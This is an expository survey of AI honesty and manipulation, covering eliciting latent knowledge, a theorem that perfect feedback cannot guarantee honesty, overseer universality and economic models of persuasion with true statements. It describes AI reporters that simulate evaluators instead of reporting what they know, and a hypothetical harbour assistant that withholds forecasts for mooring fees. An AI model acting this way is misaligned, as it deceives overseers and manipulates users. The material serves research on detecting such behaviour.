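The theorem shows only that the assistant cannot count on every listener who forecasts equally well to understand such concepts. It does not imply that they are untranslatable, since a sailor who has studied meteorology will understand "low pressure". It also does not explain how people come to share the many concepts that fail the conditions.

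The requirement of equal predictions is also awkward, because people usually ask an AI for explanations when it can predict things that they can't. The theorem still applies to observations about which the two agents make the same predictions, even if they disagree about others. But the agreement has to be exact. According to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, two agents whose predictions agree only approximately may have natural latents that do not match.

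Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation exists, agents must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which variables. A translation can also leave a misunderstanding in place. For the sailor who thinks that falling barometers cause storms, "the barometer is falling" is a perfect translation of "the pressure is low", since both are true on the same days, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

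### Reporting a belief or predicting a judgement

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that controls a vault to protect a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these videos, the diamond appears safe only because somebody has tampered with the camera. The AI must have some internal representation of the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. Getting a model to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

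An obvious approach is to add a part to the network, called the reporter, that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly.

A direct translator converts the AI's variables into the listener's. A listener might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the AI has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and gives the matching description. This is possible only if the AI's variables determine the listener's. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that they do when the listener's concept is a natural latent and the theorem's other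 assumptions hold.

A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from watching it, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person that it is.

Both reporters give the same answers in training, so they get the same score. But if people sometimes mislabel a situation, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

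Using better-informed people does not remove the problem. The developers could ask someone to plan a theft and then label the resulting video, since the planner knows what really happened. They could also give the planner AI assistants. In each case, Christiano and colleagues describe a simulator that reasons as well as the best-informed person. It fails only when the AI uses something that person doesn't understand.

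### Honesty and truthfulness in a causal diagram

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formulate the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are causal models with added variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. The diagram has five kinds of variable:

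- Y is whether the sun shone. Nobody observes it directly.
- M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the temperature, rainfall and wind speed in a weather report. They depend partly on Y.
- Q is the question.
- D is the AI's answer. Arrows lead into it from the question and the three measurements.
- U is the reward in training. It can depend on the question, the answer and the measurements, but no arrow leads to it from Y, because the developers cannot reward what they cannot see.

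One such diagram describes the real environment and another describes the agent's beliefs about it. For a question about Y, the two properties are:

- **Truthful.** The answer y is truthful if Y = y in the real environment.
- **Honest.** The answer y is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given what it has observed: P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

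A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a call that is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. This call is also honest, but the error comes from the referee's model, because the referee had the information needed to make the right call.

An honest answer in this sense is a best guess with no indication of confidence. If the harbour assistant gives a storm a probability of 0.4, its honest answer to "Will there be a storm?" is "no". A sailor who acts on this answer will go out, although staying ashore is the better choice at any probability above 0.25. Friedl and colleagues say that a question asking for probabilities would need a different definition. Their definition also makes the physics teacher dishonest, because the teacher does not believe the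 Bohr model.

### When rewarding true answers is enough

Developers usually cannot read an AI's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. For example, suppose a referee is rewarded for each correct call, and an infallible video review checks every call. The referee's best policy is to make the call they think is most likely to be right, which is also the honest call.

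Friedl and colleagues also prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. The agent has enough information if its observations always determine the true answer. It is capable enough if it chooses nearly optimal answers however the environment changes, for instance after a wind gauge jams. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had shown earlier that in almost all environments such an agent must have a nearly correct causal model. A perfectly correct model would give the true answer a probability of 1, so a nearly correct one gives it more than 0.5, and the agent's best guess is right.

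The proof assumes that the answer affects the reward only directly, and not by changing anything else the reward depends on. This assumption holds for a quiz about yesterday's sunshine, but not for an adviser whose reward depends on what the listener does next, as in Harding and colleagues' model of explanation.

### Why perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty

The impossibility theorem concerns an agent trained on the judgements of an evaluator, such as the developers. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives that guess an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

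Suppose the developers infer sunshine from warm, dry weather, and this inference is correct for every day in the training data. Later, wildfire smoke hides the sun on a warm, dry day. The AI infers the smoke from a slightly low temperature that the developers would overlook.

| Day | Developers' judgement | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in training | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
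| Overcast, in training | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Smoky, after training | Sunny | Not sunny | Sunny |

The proof generalises this example.

1. Take two possible goals for an agent: giving the answer most likely to be true, and matching the evaluator's judgement.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so both goals favour exactly the same answers there.
3. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation therefore gets full marks in training.
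4. By assumption, the training could produce any agent that gets full marks, so it could produce this one.
5. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer even though its own model contains the right one.

The result would be worse if the training data included smoky days and the developers always labelled them sunny. Under the same assumptions as their positive result, Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest reward is dishonest. Random mistakes do less damage, because an agent that cannot predict them may still do best by answering honestly.

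### Which training methods the theorem covers

The theorem applies to a training strategy that meets four conditions:

- The reward is the evaluator's best guess, based only on what the evaluator can observe.
- The evaluator is always right in training.
- The evaluator is wrong in at least one kind of situation that the training leaves out.
- The strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

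Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour. The proof relies mainly on the condition of indifference. Real training methods favour some networks, such as simpler ones, over others that score equally well, but nobody has shown whether this favours honest reporters. Because indifference depends on what the developers know, a method that always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent if the developers had no way of knowing this. The theorem establishes that a perfect score in training is never enough to show that an agent is honest, but it does not establish how likely the bad outcome is.

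The theorem would not apply if the evaluator were right in every situation, because an evaluation simulator would then give only true answers. It would also not apply if the developers used a strategy that they knew favoured the honest reporter for some reason other than its score. Raising the standard for accepting an agent does not help, because it rules out weak agents but both the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator still pass.

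Developers could look for such a reason in the reporter's internal structure. Christiano and colleagues had already considered several penalties based on that structure, and for each they described a case in which training might still produce the human simulator.

| What to penalise | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the AI's own model is large enough, the dictionary becomes longer than the model of human reasoning |
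| Computing time | It can look up what the AI has already worked out | The training questions may be easy enough for the simulator to answer cheaply |
| Use of the final steps of the AI's prediction | It can answer once the AI has predicted the theft, while the simulator has to wait for the video | After a robber tampers with the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
| Working with many different AIs | It fits the variables of one AI, while the simulator needs only the predicted video | The simulator can check which AI it is attached to and talk nonsense with any other |

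These counterexamples show that the penalties could fail, but not that they usually would. Christiano and colleagues looked for methods that work in the worst case, and they thought a version of the penalty on computing time might still succeed with the right training data.

In a more recent approach, described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), developers train a language model on judgements of varying quality, each labelled with its quality. When the model is in use, they ask it for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. The method relies on evidence that models often contain knowledge they do not express, including earlier research that found directions in a network's internal activity that track whether statements are true. But the training data contains no judgements from an ideal evaluator, so a model could still learn to predict the judgements of a very careful person who is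 sometimes wrong.

### An overseer who knows everything the AI knows

Christiano's earlier *Towards formalizing universality* tried to define an evaluator that an AI could not fool. This evaluator might be a large team of people, or a person judging a debate between two AIs.

It is hard to define what it means for the overseer to know more than the AI. Requiring every one of the overseer's beliefs to be more accurate than the AI's would be too strict, because true information often makes some beliefs less accurate. For example, a sailor who sees the barometer fall will think a storm is more likely. If the day stays calm, the sailor's forecast was less accurate than that of a sailor who didn't look.

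Christiano's definition therefore adds a third party who judges the other two. Let E stand for the judge's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the AI's. The overseer dominates the AI from the judge's point of view if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

This means that the judge keeps trusting the overseer's beliefs, whatever the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the harbour master hears that the overseer gives a storm a probability of 0.2 and the AI gives it 0.67. If the overseer dominates the AI, the harbour master settles on 0.2. If the AI's figure would raise the harbour master's estimate at all, then the harbour master thinks the AI has some information that the overseer lacks.

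A method of building overseers is universal if, for any computation, it yields an overseer that dominates the computation under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. The overseer may be somewhat more powerful than the computation and may be able to inspect it. If an AI proposed a computer design with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker take control, an overseer built by a universal method would know about the flaw too.

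Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in the definition. It is meant to exclude methods of attributing beliefs that themselves solve the hard part of the problem. A commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first making assumptions about how the agent is irrational. Replying to a similar question, Christiano said that the definition does not assume a single correct set of beliefs, because the overseer has to dominate every set that a reasonable method produces.

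The definition also depends on the judge. An overseer must know every fact that the judge knows, so an overseer that is universal for one judge may not be universal for another. A judge can also be wrong to trust the overseer.

Christiano worried most about computations that work well for reasons nobody understands. Suppose an AI predicts what will happen in a room with two people in it by simulating every atom. The simulation contains a lot of information about the people, but none of its variables refers to a person. To dominate this computation, the overseer has to find a hypothesis that connects atoms to people. Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the physics.

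Another of his examples is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers to maximise a formula. The numbers amount to beliefs about many features of the world, but the overseer would have to work out which number concerns which feature. This is another case of ontology mismatch, so a universal overseer would already have to be able to translate the AI's concepts. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues concluded that debate and similar methods would not solve the problem even if they worked as well as anyone could hope.

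### Honest answers that explain nothing

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and they wonder what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model. Each question asks for the value of one shared variable, so their definition of the problem excludes "why" questions, and they leave questions about causes to future work. An AI that solved the problem would honestly tell the vault's owner that the diamond is gone, but it need not be able to explain how the thief got in.

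The honest account might not help the owner. In one of Christiano and colleagues' cases, the attack corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, by exploiting transistor physics that no human knows. A complete report of what the AI believes about the transistors would be honest, but the owner couldn't understand it. Explaining the theft takes more than honesty, because the AI would also have to teach the owner some new concepts or find a simpler account in familiar ones, and in both cases choose what to leave out.

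An honest reporter also answers only the questions that people ask, so the harbour assistant could still keep quiet about the weather ship.

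## How true statements can mislead

Checking whether statements are true is the simplest way to separate explanation from manipulation, but it fails because true statements can also manipulate. The harbour assistant, for example, truthfully mentions the falling barometer but leaves out the weather ship. A rule that explanations must make the listener's beliefs more accurate would arguably exclude this case, since the sailor ends up with a worse forecast. But a comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post describes a case that even this rule doesn't exclude, in which true data make the listener's beliefs more accurate and their decision worse.

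### True data about one of two machines

The listener has to choose between two slot machines (a two-armed bandit problem). They expect the red machine to return 1 per play and the blue machine to return 2. Their uncertainty about each figure is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The true returns are 1/2 for red and 2/3 for blue. The listener overestimates both machines but ranks them correctly, so they play the blue one and get 2/3.

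The speaker now shows them a long, genuine record of payouts from the blue machine, and their estimate for it falls to 2/3. They have learnt nothing about the red machine, which they still expect to return 1, so they switch to it and get 1/2. The true record has lowered their return by 1/6 per play, a quarter of what they were getting.

A short record is enough. If single payouts also have a variance of 1, then n payouts averaging 2/3 move the estimate for the blue machine to:

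(2 + n × 2/3) / (1 + n)

This equals 1 after three payouts and 0.93 after four, at which point the listener switches.

The listener's estimate for the blue machine was off by 4/3 and is now exactly right, while their estimate for the red machine is still off by 1/2. They would do better in an exam about the blue machine, and their only new mistakes would be on questions that compare the two machines. If they keep playing, they will discover the error, because three payouts averaging 1/2 lower their estimate for the red machine to 0.625 and they go back to the blue one. This correction takes repeated tries, which somebody choosing a house or an operation does not get.

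The commenter argued that doing this intentionally should count as manipulation. A test of truth cannot count it, since every number was genuine.

### Why free information can still do harm

This seems to conflict with a theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility by the agent's own lights. If s is what the agent might learn and a is an action, then:

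E[max E[U(a) | s]] ≥ max E[U(a)], taking each maximum over the actions a

The left side is the value of learning s and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent who has learnt s can still do what they would have done without it. The difference is the value of information. For the sailor, sailing without a forecast is worth 2. With a barometer, the sailor sails on the 70 days in 100 when it does not fall, all of which are calm, and stays ashore on the other 30. This policy is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the barometer is worth 7 − 2 = 5.

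The theorem concerns averages. On 10 of those 30 days the weather stays calm, and the sailor misses a pleasant trip because of the barometer. Similarly, before seeing the record, the gambler thinks there is a 16% chance that the blue machine returns less than 1. They would want to switch if it did, so they expect to gain about 0.08 by finding out. But the speaker, who knows the true returns, can calculate that the gambler will lose 0.17.

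The theorem also assumes that the listener knows how the information reaches them. A screen that always displays the blue machine's record would satisfy this. But suppose the speaker knows both returns and shows the blue record only when the blue machine returns less than 1 and the red machine returns even less. A listener who takes the record at face value then switches to the red machine only when it is worse. They lose on average, even if their original beliefs were reasonable. A listener who knew the speaker's rule would infer from the record that the red machine is worse, and would stay with the blue one.

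Another commenter on Armstrong's post proposed value of information as the guide for an AI. The AI would use a rough model of the user's beliefs and preferences to estimate what each piece of information was worth to them, and choose what to share accordingly. Nobody would have to specify a state of mind for the AI to aim at. The commenter who had described the slot machines raised three objections:

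- A true statement that only makes somebody sadder is useless to them, but telling it to them does not seem manipulative.
- Requiring the most valuable information makes manipulation a matter of degree, when it seems to be a difference in kind. Requiring only a positive value might be better.
- By the listener's own beliefs, value of information is never negative, so it cannot identify information that will do harm.

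The other commenter replied that value has to be subjective, since learning that a cake contains chocolate is worth more to people who like chocolate. This is true of preferences, but it doesn't answer the third objection, which is about beliefs. Calculating the gain using the speaker's beliefs instead would classify the slot machine record as harmful, but it would also allow helpful lies.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's motive

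*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a speaker can benefit from choosing the evidence when the listener is fully rational and knows what the speaker is doing. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both think 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the result in full.

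The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a fraction q of the innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the judge calculates:

P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

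If the investigation incriminates a defendant, the probability that the defendant is guilty is at least 0.5 as long as q, the chance that it incriminates an innocent defendant, is no more than 3/7. At q = 3/7, out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. No investigation can lead to a higher conviction rate, because the judge's probabilities of guilt have to average 0.3 across all defendants and each conviction needs a probability of at least 0.5, so the judge can convict at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of them.

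The judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as acquitting everybody would give. So the information does no harm, as the theorem requires, but only the prosecutor benefits from it.

A harbour assistant that earns mooring fees could design a storm alarm on the same principle. Suppose a sailor will stay ashore only if the probability of a storm is at least 0.25, and 20 days out of 100 are stormy. If the alarm sounds before all 20 storms and on 60 of the 80 calm days, the probability of a storm when it sounds is 20/80, or exactly 0.25. If the sailor stays ashore in a tie, the alarm keeps the boat in the harbour on 80 days out of 100. The sailor knows how the alarm works and believes nothing false, so it is hard to call this deception. But the assistant has deliberately designed an alarm that is worthless to the sailor as their only source of forecasts.

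In *Bayesian persuasion*, Tadepalli, an economist interested in persuasive AI, doubts that the model can be applied literally, because listing the possible states of the world would usually be impossible in practice.

### What silence gives away

The prosecutor has to report the result, but most speakers can keep quiet. Economists have studied this since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed speakers who cannot say anything false but can be as vague as they like. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes the speaker in these models as free to name any set of possibilities that includes the true one. If the speaker uses vagueness to hide bad news, a sufficiently suspicious listener can work out what it is. Economists call this result unravelling.

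Suppose each person selling a boat has a surveyor's grade for it from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If no seller showed the grade, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The remaining grades would average 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers would be right to assume that a silent seller's boat has the lowest grade.

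The same reasoning can help the sailor. Suppose the barometer is falling, the ship reports every day, and the sailor knows that the assistant wants the boat to stay in the harbour. If the ship had reported clouds, the assistant would have mentioned it. The sailor therefore infers from the assistant's silence that the ship reported clear skies. This puts the probability of a storm at 0.2, so the sailor goes out.

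But this fails if the sailor isn't sure that there is a report. Suppose the ship gets through on only half the days, at random. Of the 30 days with a falling barometer, the assistant is silent on 15 because it has no report, and 10 of those are stormy. It is silent on another 5 because it is hiding a clear report, and 1 of those is stormy. The probability of a storm when the assistant is silent is therefore 11/20 = 0.55, so the sailor stays ashore, and the assistant can hide every clear report. The sailor would be suspicious enough of silence to go out only if the ship got through on more than 96% of days.

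A speaker may also withhold information because disclosing it costs too much. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure is possible only if every speaker does at least as well by paying to disclose as by being taken for the worst case. If showing the survey costs 1.5, the seller of a boat with a grade of 2 is left with 0.5 after showing it. Buyers pay 1 for the worst boat, so the seller does better by keeping quiet. Explanations always face a similar constraint, because the listener's time is limited.

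| Result | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of free information | The listener does not expect to lose by learning more | The listener knows how the source selects information and updates by Bayes' rule |
| Bayesian persuasion | The speaker can gain by designing the evidence | They share a prior; the speaker commits to an investigation and cannot hide or distort the result; the listener knows which investigation it was |
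| Unravelling | The listener can infer what the speaker withholds | The listener knows that the speaker has evidence and what the speaker wants; the speaker cannot lie; disclosure is cheap |

All three models assume that the listener understands where the information comes from. Kamenica (2019) states this assumption for Bayesian persuasion in a review of the field. The assumption is often false outside the models. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A customer who doesn't know what other charts exist cannot tell what the salesman chose this one to hide.

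### Three heads out of ten

*Filtered evidence* is evidence that somebody has selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may leave things out but must not say anything false. He points to the box's blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds.

A coin makes it possible to calculate what such evidence is worth. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a coin lands either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If both kinds of coin were equally likely at first, the same report supports very different conclusions:

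| How the reporter chose the flips | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three before looking | 0.89 |
| Picked three heads at random, having seen at least three | 0.59 |
| Reported every head and no tails | 0.06 |

In the last case, the other seven flips must have been tails.

This calculation is easy because the listener can work out what each rule would produce. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that filtered evidence causes trouble for Bayesian reasoning itself. He connects the problem to logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows) and to earlier work on "trolling" mathematicians by choosing which theorems to prove to them.

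Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture A a probability of 0.5, and a troll wants to lower it. The troll finds a theorem B that the mathematician doesn't know is true and also rates at 0.5, independently of A. The troll then proves "if A, then B". This holds whether or not A is true, because B is true. But it rules out one of the mathematician's four equally likely cases, the one with A and without B, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. A second theorem of this kind lowers it to 1/5, and a third to 1/9. The troll can instead raise the probability by finding false statements B and proving "if B, then A".

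To discount this properly, the mathematician would need to know how many such theorems the troll had to choose from. That means knowing which unproved statements are theorems, and no algorithm can decide this for mathematics in general. People are in a similar position when they listen to an expert who can draw on facts they have never heard of.

### True data and a false cause

Listeners can be misled even when they carefully compare rival explanations. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a speaker who chooses which variables a listener gets to see. The data on those variables are always correct, and the listener accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative.

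One example is the MBA, whose holders earn more on average. Suppose the degree does nothing for earnings, and the correlation exists because able and sociable people both earn more and take more degrees. An employee suspects something similar, that high earners simply choose to do MBAs. The business school responds with a campaign about a third variable, job experience, which is unrelated to having an MBA overall but related to it among people with the same earnings. With only these three variables, that pattern is possible only if experience and the degree both affect earnings. If earnings led people to take degrees, then experience, which raises earnings, would be correlated with degrees overall. The employee therefore wrongly concludes, from true data and valid reasoning, that an MBA raises pay.

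Correcting the mistake is much harder, because the employer has to reveal every common cause, while the school needed only one extra variable. If the employer points out that ability affects both degrees and earnings, the two are still correlated among equally able people, because social skills also affect both. But Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that the school cannot select variables that would persuade this listener that causation runs in the opposite direction from the truth.

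The employee errs by considering only the variables they have heard of. They could avoid this by always allowing for an unmentioned common cause, but then they could rarely accept a causal explanation from anyone.

### Explanation and rationalization

A teacher who looks for the most convincing way to explain something seems to be doing the same thing as the clever arguer. Demski's *Explanation vs Rationalization* examines how they differ. Teachers should use the best explanation they can find, even if it isn't the first one they heard. A rule of giving only the reasoning that originally convinced you would keep you from selecting arguments for effect, but it would also forbid these better explanations. Similarly, mathematicians often believe a conjecture on intuition and then, quite legitimately, look for a proof to convince other people.

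Demski argues that searching for support for a conclusion you have already reached is harmless if you are looking for a "gears-level" explanation (roughly, one that lays out how something works precisely enough for others to judge its parts). Such explanations are hard to adjust to fit a conclusion chosen in advance. A proof leaves almost no room for this. There is a little more room when a physicist answers a question about gyroscopes from experience and then finds the principles to support the answer, and plenty when an interior designer explains where your sofa should go. Demski admits not knowing how to draw the line cleanly in practice.

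A commenter suggested asking whether the argument would be hard to find if the claim were false, even for someone who went looking. This seems a better test, because it explains why a listener can accept a proof from an enemy. The troll's proofs all pass this test because they are valid, but the troll still misleads by choosing what to prove.

Even a biased argument can be informative if the listener knows how hard the speaker tried. Demski notes that if someone has tried their hardest to make a case and it is still weak, that is evidence against their conclusion.

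### Taking highlights at face value

Some software helps people by picking out a few facts about a case, such as the most relevant lines of a job application. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare two kinds of user. A naive user updates on the highlighted facts alone. A sophisticated user also updates on the algorithm's choice of them:

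- **Naive:** P(case | highlighted facts)
- **Sophisticated:** P(case | highlighted facts, and the algorithm chose these)

A true highlight can do harm even when the algorithm has the same objective as the user. Suppose a house may have damp or subsidence but never both, and the three possibilities (damp, subsidence, neither) are equally likely. This house has neither. If the algorithm highlights "no damp", a naive user raises the probability of subsidence from 1/3 to 1/2. The sum of squared errors in the user's probabilities for the two defects then rises from 2/9 to 1/4, so highlighting nothing would have been better. A sophisticated user who knows that the algorithm always highlights a defect when there is one would conclude that the house is sound.

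The best highlighting rules for sophisticated users can work like codes. With two yes-or-no features, the algorithm could highlight the first when they match and the second when they differ, so one highlight reveals both values. A naive user would learn only the value of the highlighted feature. Finding the best rule for sophisticated users is also NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive users instead.

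They simulated such users with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, each with 44 features. The users had to estimate the hidden price and the other features they had not seen. A user with no information would have a loss of 1.

| What the naive user sees | Loss |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 features except the price | 0.236 |
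| As many as help, chosen for each home (median 25) | 0.132 |

Users did better with ten well-chosen facts than with all the facts, because the algorithm had access to the answers and could leave out facts that would mislead them. An algorithm designed for another purpose could select facts that lead users towards a wrong price. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that highlighting can be used to deceive in this way.

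On the real homes, a simulated sophisticated user who saw one feature had a loss of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the naive user. The sophisticated user did better on artificial data that fitted the user's assumptions. Guo and Spiess attribute the difference to a wrong model of the housing market, which suggests that reading meaning into a speaker's choices can mislead a listener who misunderstands the subject.

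*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) modelled listeners hearing selective truths, as when a drug company's researcher reports that some patients improved but not that most didn't. Credulous listeners learnt quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuaders easily swayed them. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, took longer but got closer to the truth, even with a speaker who sought only to persuade.

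Language models often behave like the credulous listeners. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65% of the unsupported rumours that individually true posts hinted at. The evidence about people is less clear. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders who used misleading but technically true statements succeeded more often in one analysis, but only flattery predicted success in another.

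### Checking a few claims

A listener who cannot work out a speaker's motives could check some of what the speaker says. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tests this with two agents, both running on the language model GPT-4.1. A Trader proposes a deal, and a Risk Manager approves or rejects it. The Trader attaches a short text and a fixed set of checkable claims about its intent, its confidence and whether the deal stays within two risk limits. The Risk Manager audits some proposals at random. It also rejects borderline proposals that lack the claims, so omitting them counts against the Trader, as in unravelling.

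Suppose the Trader gains V if a bad deal gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it, which happens with probability p. If honest and false reports cost the same to write, honesty pays when:

p × (V + L) ≥ V

With V = 1 and L = 2, p has to be at least 1/3. With V = 2 and L = 1, which Bańka and Chudziak call high temptation, p has to be at least 2/3.

The Risk Manager approved more than 96% of borderline but acceptable deals when the Trader supplied claims, and at most about 9% when it didn't. Much of this gap follows from the rule about missing claims. Fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the limits in these tests, even with no audits. In the tests of temptation, the Risk Manager audited 30% of proposals, so p could not exceed 0.3 and lying should have benefited the Trader in both cases above. But only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved deals were bad. The formula cannot explain the Trader's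 good behaviour, and GPT-4.1 may have made little effort to cheat. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test free-text explanations without the claims, and that their auditor always had access to the truth.

The fixed list may be more useful than the audits, because it stops the Trader from choosing which subjects to mention. But somebody has to know in advance which facts matter. This is feasible for a trading desk, whereas the sailor might never think to list a weather ship.

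### Learning the speaker's rule

A listener who knows a speaker's habits well enough can learn even from lies. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) represents those habits as a relation between what is true and what the speaker will declare. The listener works back from a declaration to the situations that could have produced it. For example, if an assistant always overstates the wind by one level, a sailor who knows this and hears "gale" can correctly conclude that the wind is one level below a gale.

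The paper also considers speakers who deliberately teach the listener a false relation. The harbour assistant could do this without saying anything untrue. It passes on every report from the weather ship for a season, until the sailor takes silence to mean that no report came. Then, on a day when the mooring fee is high, it withholds a report of clear skies. Whether "the barometer is falling" misleads the sailor that morning depends on the sailor's beliefs about the assistant, which the assistant has spent the season shaping.

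## Manipulation defined by the speaker's aims and methods

The assistant that spends a season teaching a sailor to misread its silence never says anything false, so any wrong it does must lie in its aims or methods. Philosophers have mostly defined manipulation in these terms, and AI researchers have turned some of their definitions into conditions one could check in a machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) opens with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. His reasons haven't persuaded her, but he could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, warn her that her friends will disapprove, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People ordinarily call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they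 have in common.

### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

The common definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad. Subliminal adverts would bypass reason if they worked the way people imagine. Irving's tactics make Tonya feel guilty or afraid, but she still weighs up what to do. If "bypassing reason" instead means any influence other than rational argument, it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which can move people who learn nothing new from them. It also includes dressing up for a job interview to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify. It would be odd to call either of these manipulation. Perhaps fear of lung cancer is itself rational, but then we need to know which appeals to emotion are rational, and that is close to the original question.

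Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The definition fits the harbour assistant that keeps quiet about the weather ship, but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target will almost certainly notice. Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does not hide their intentions.

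Hidden influence is also very common in honest explanation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. A surgeon has to mention one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes the argument, made by some defenders of such framing, that choosing the frame deliberately is not manipulative because the surgeon cannot avoid influencing the patient. In its counterexample, Jones is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Jones is still to blame, even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the harbour assistant has to mention either the barometer or the ship first, but it can still choose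 the order for a bad purpose.

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and a manipulator tries to make another person's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and guilt if the person has done nothing wrong. This explains how a speaker can manipulate with true statements, by using them to direct attention to the wrong thing. But the account has trouble with emotional blackmail. Suppose Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does what he wants. If he means it, she is right to believe him and to be upset, so it is hard to say how he has tricked her.

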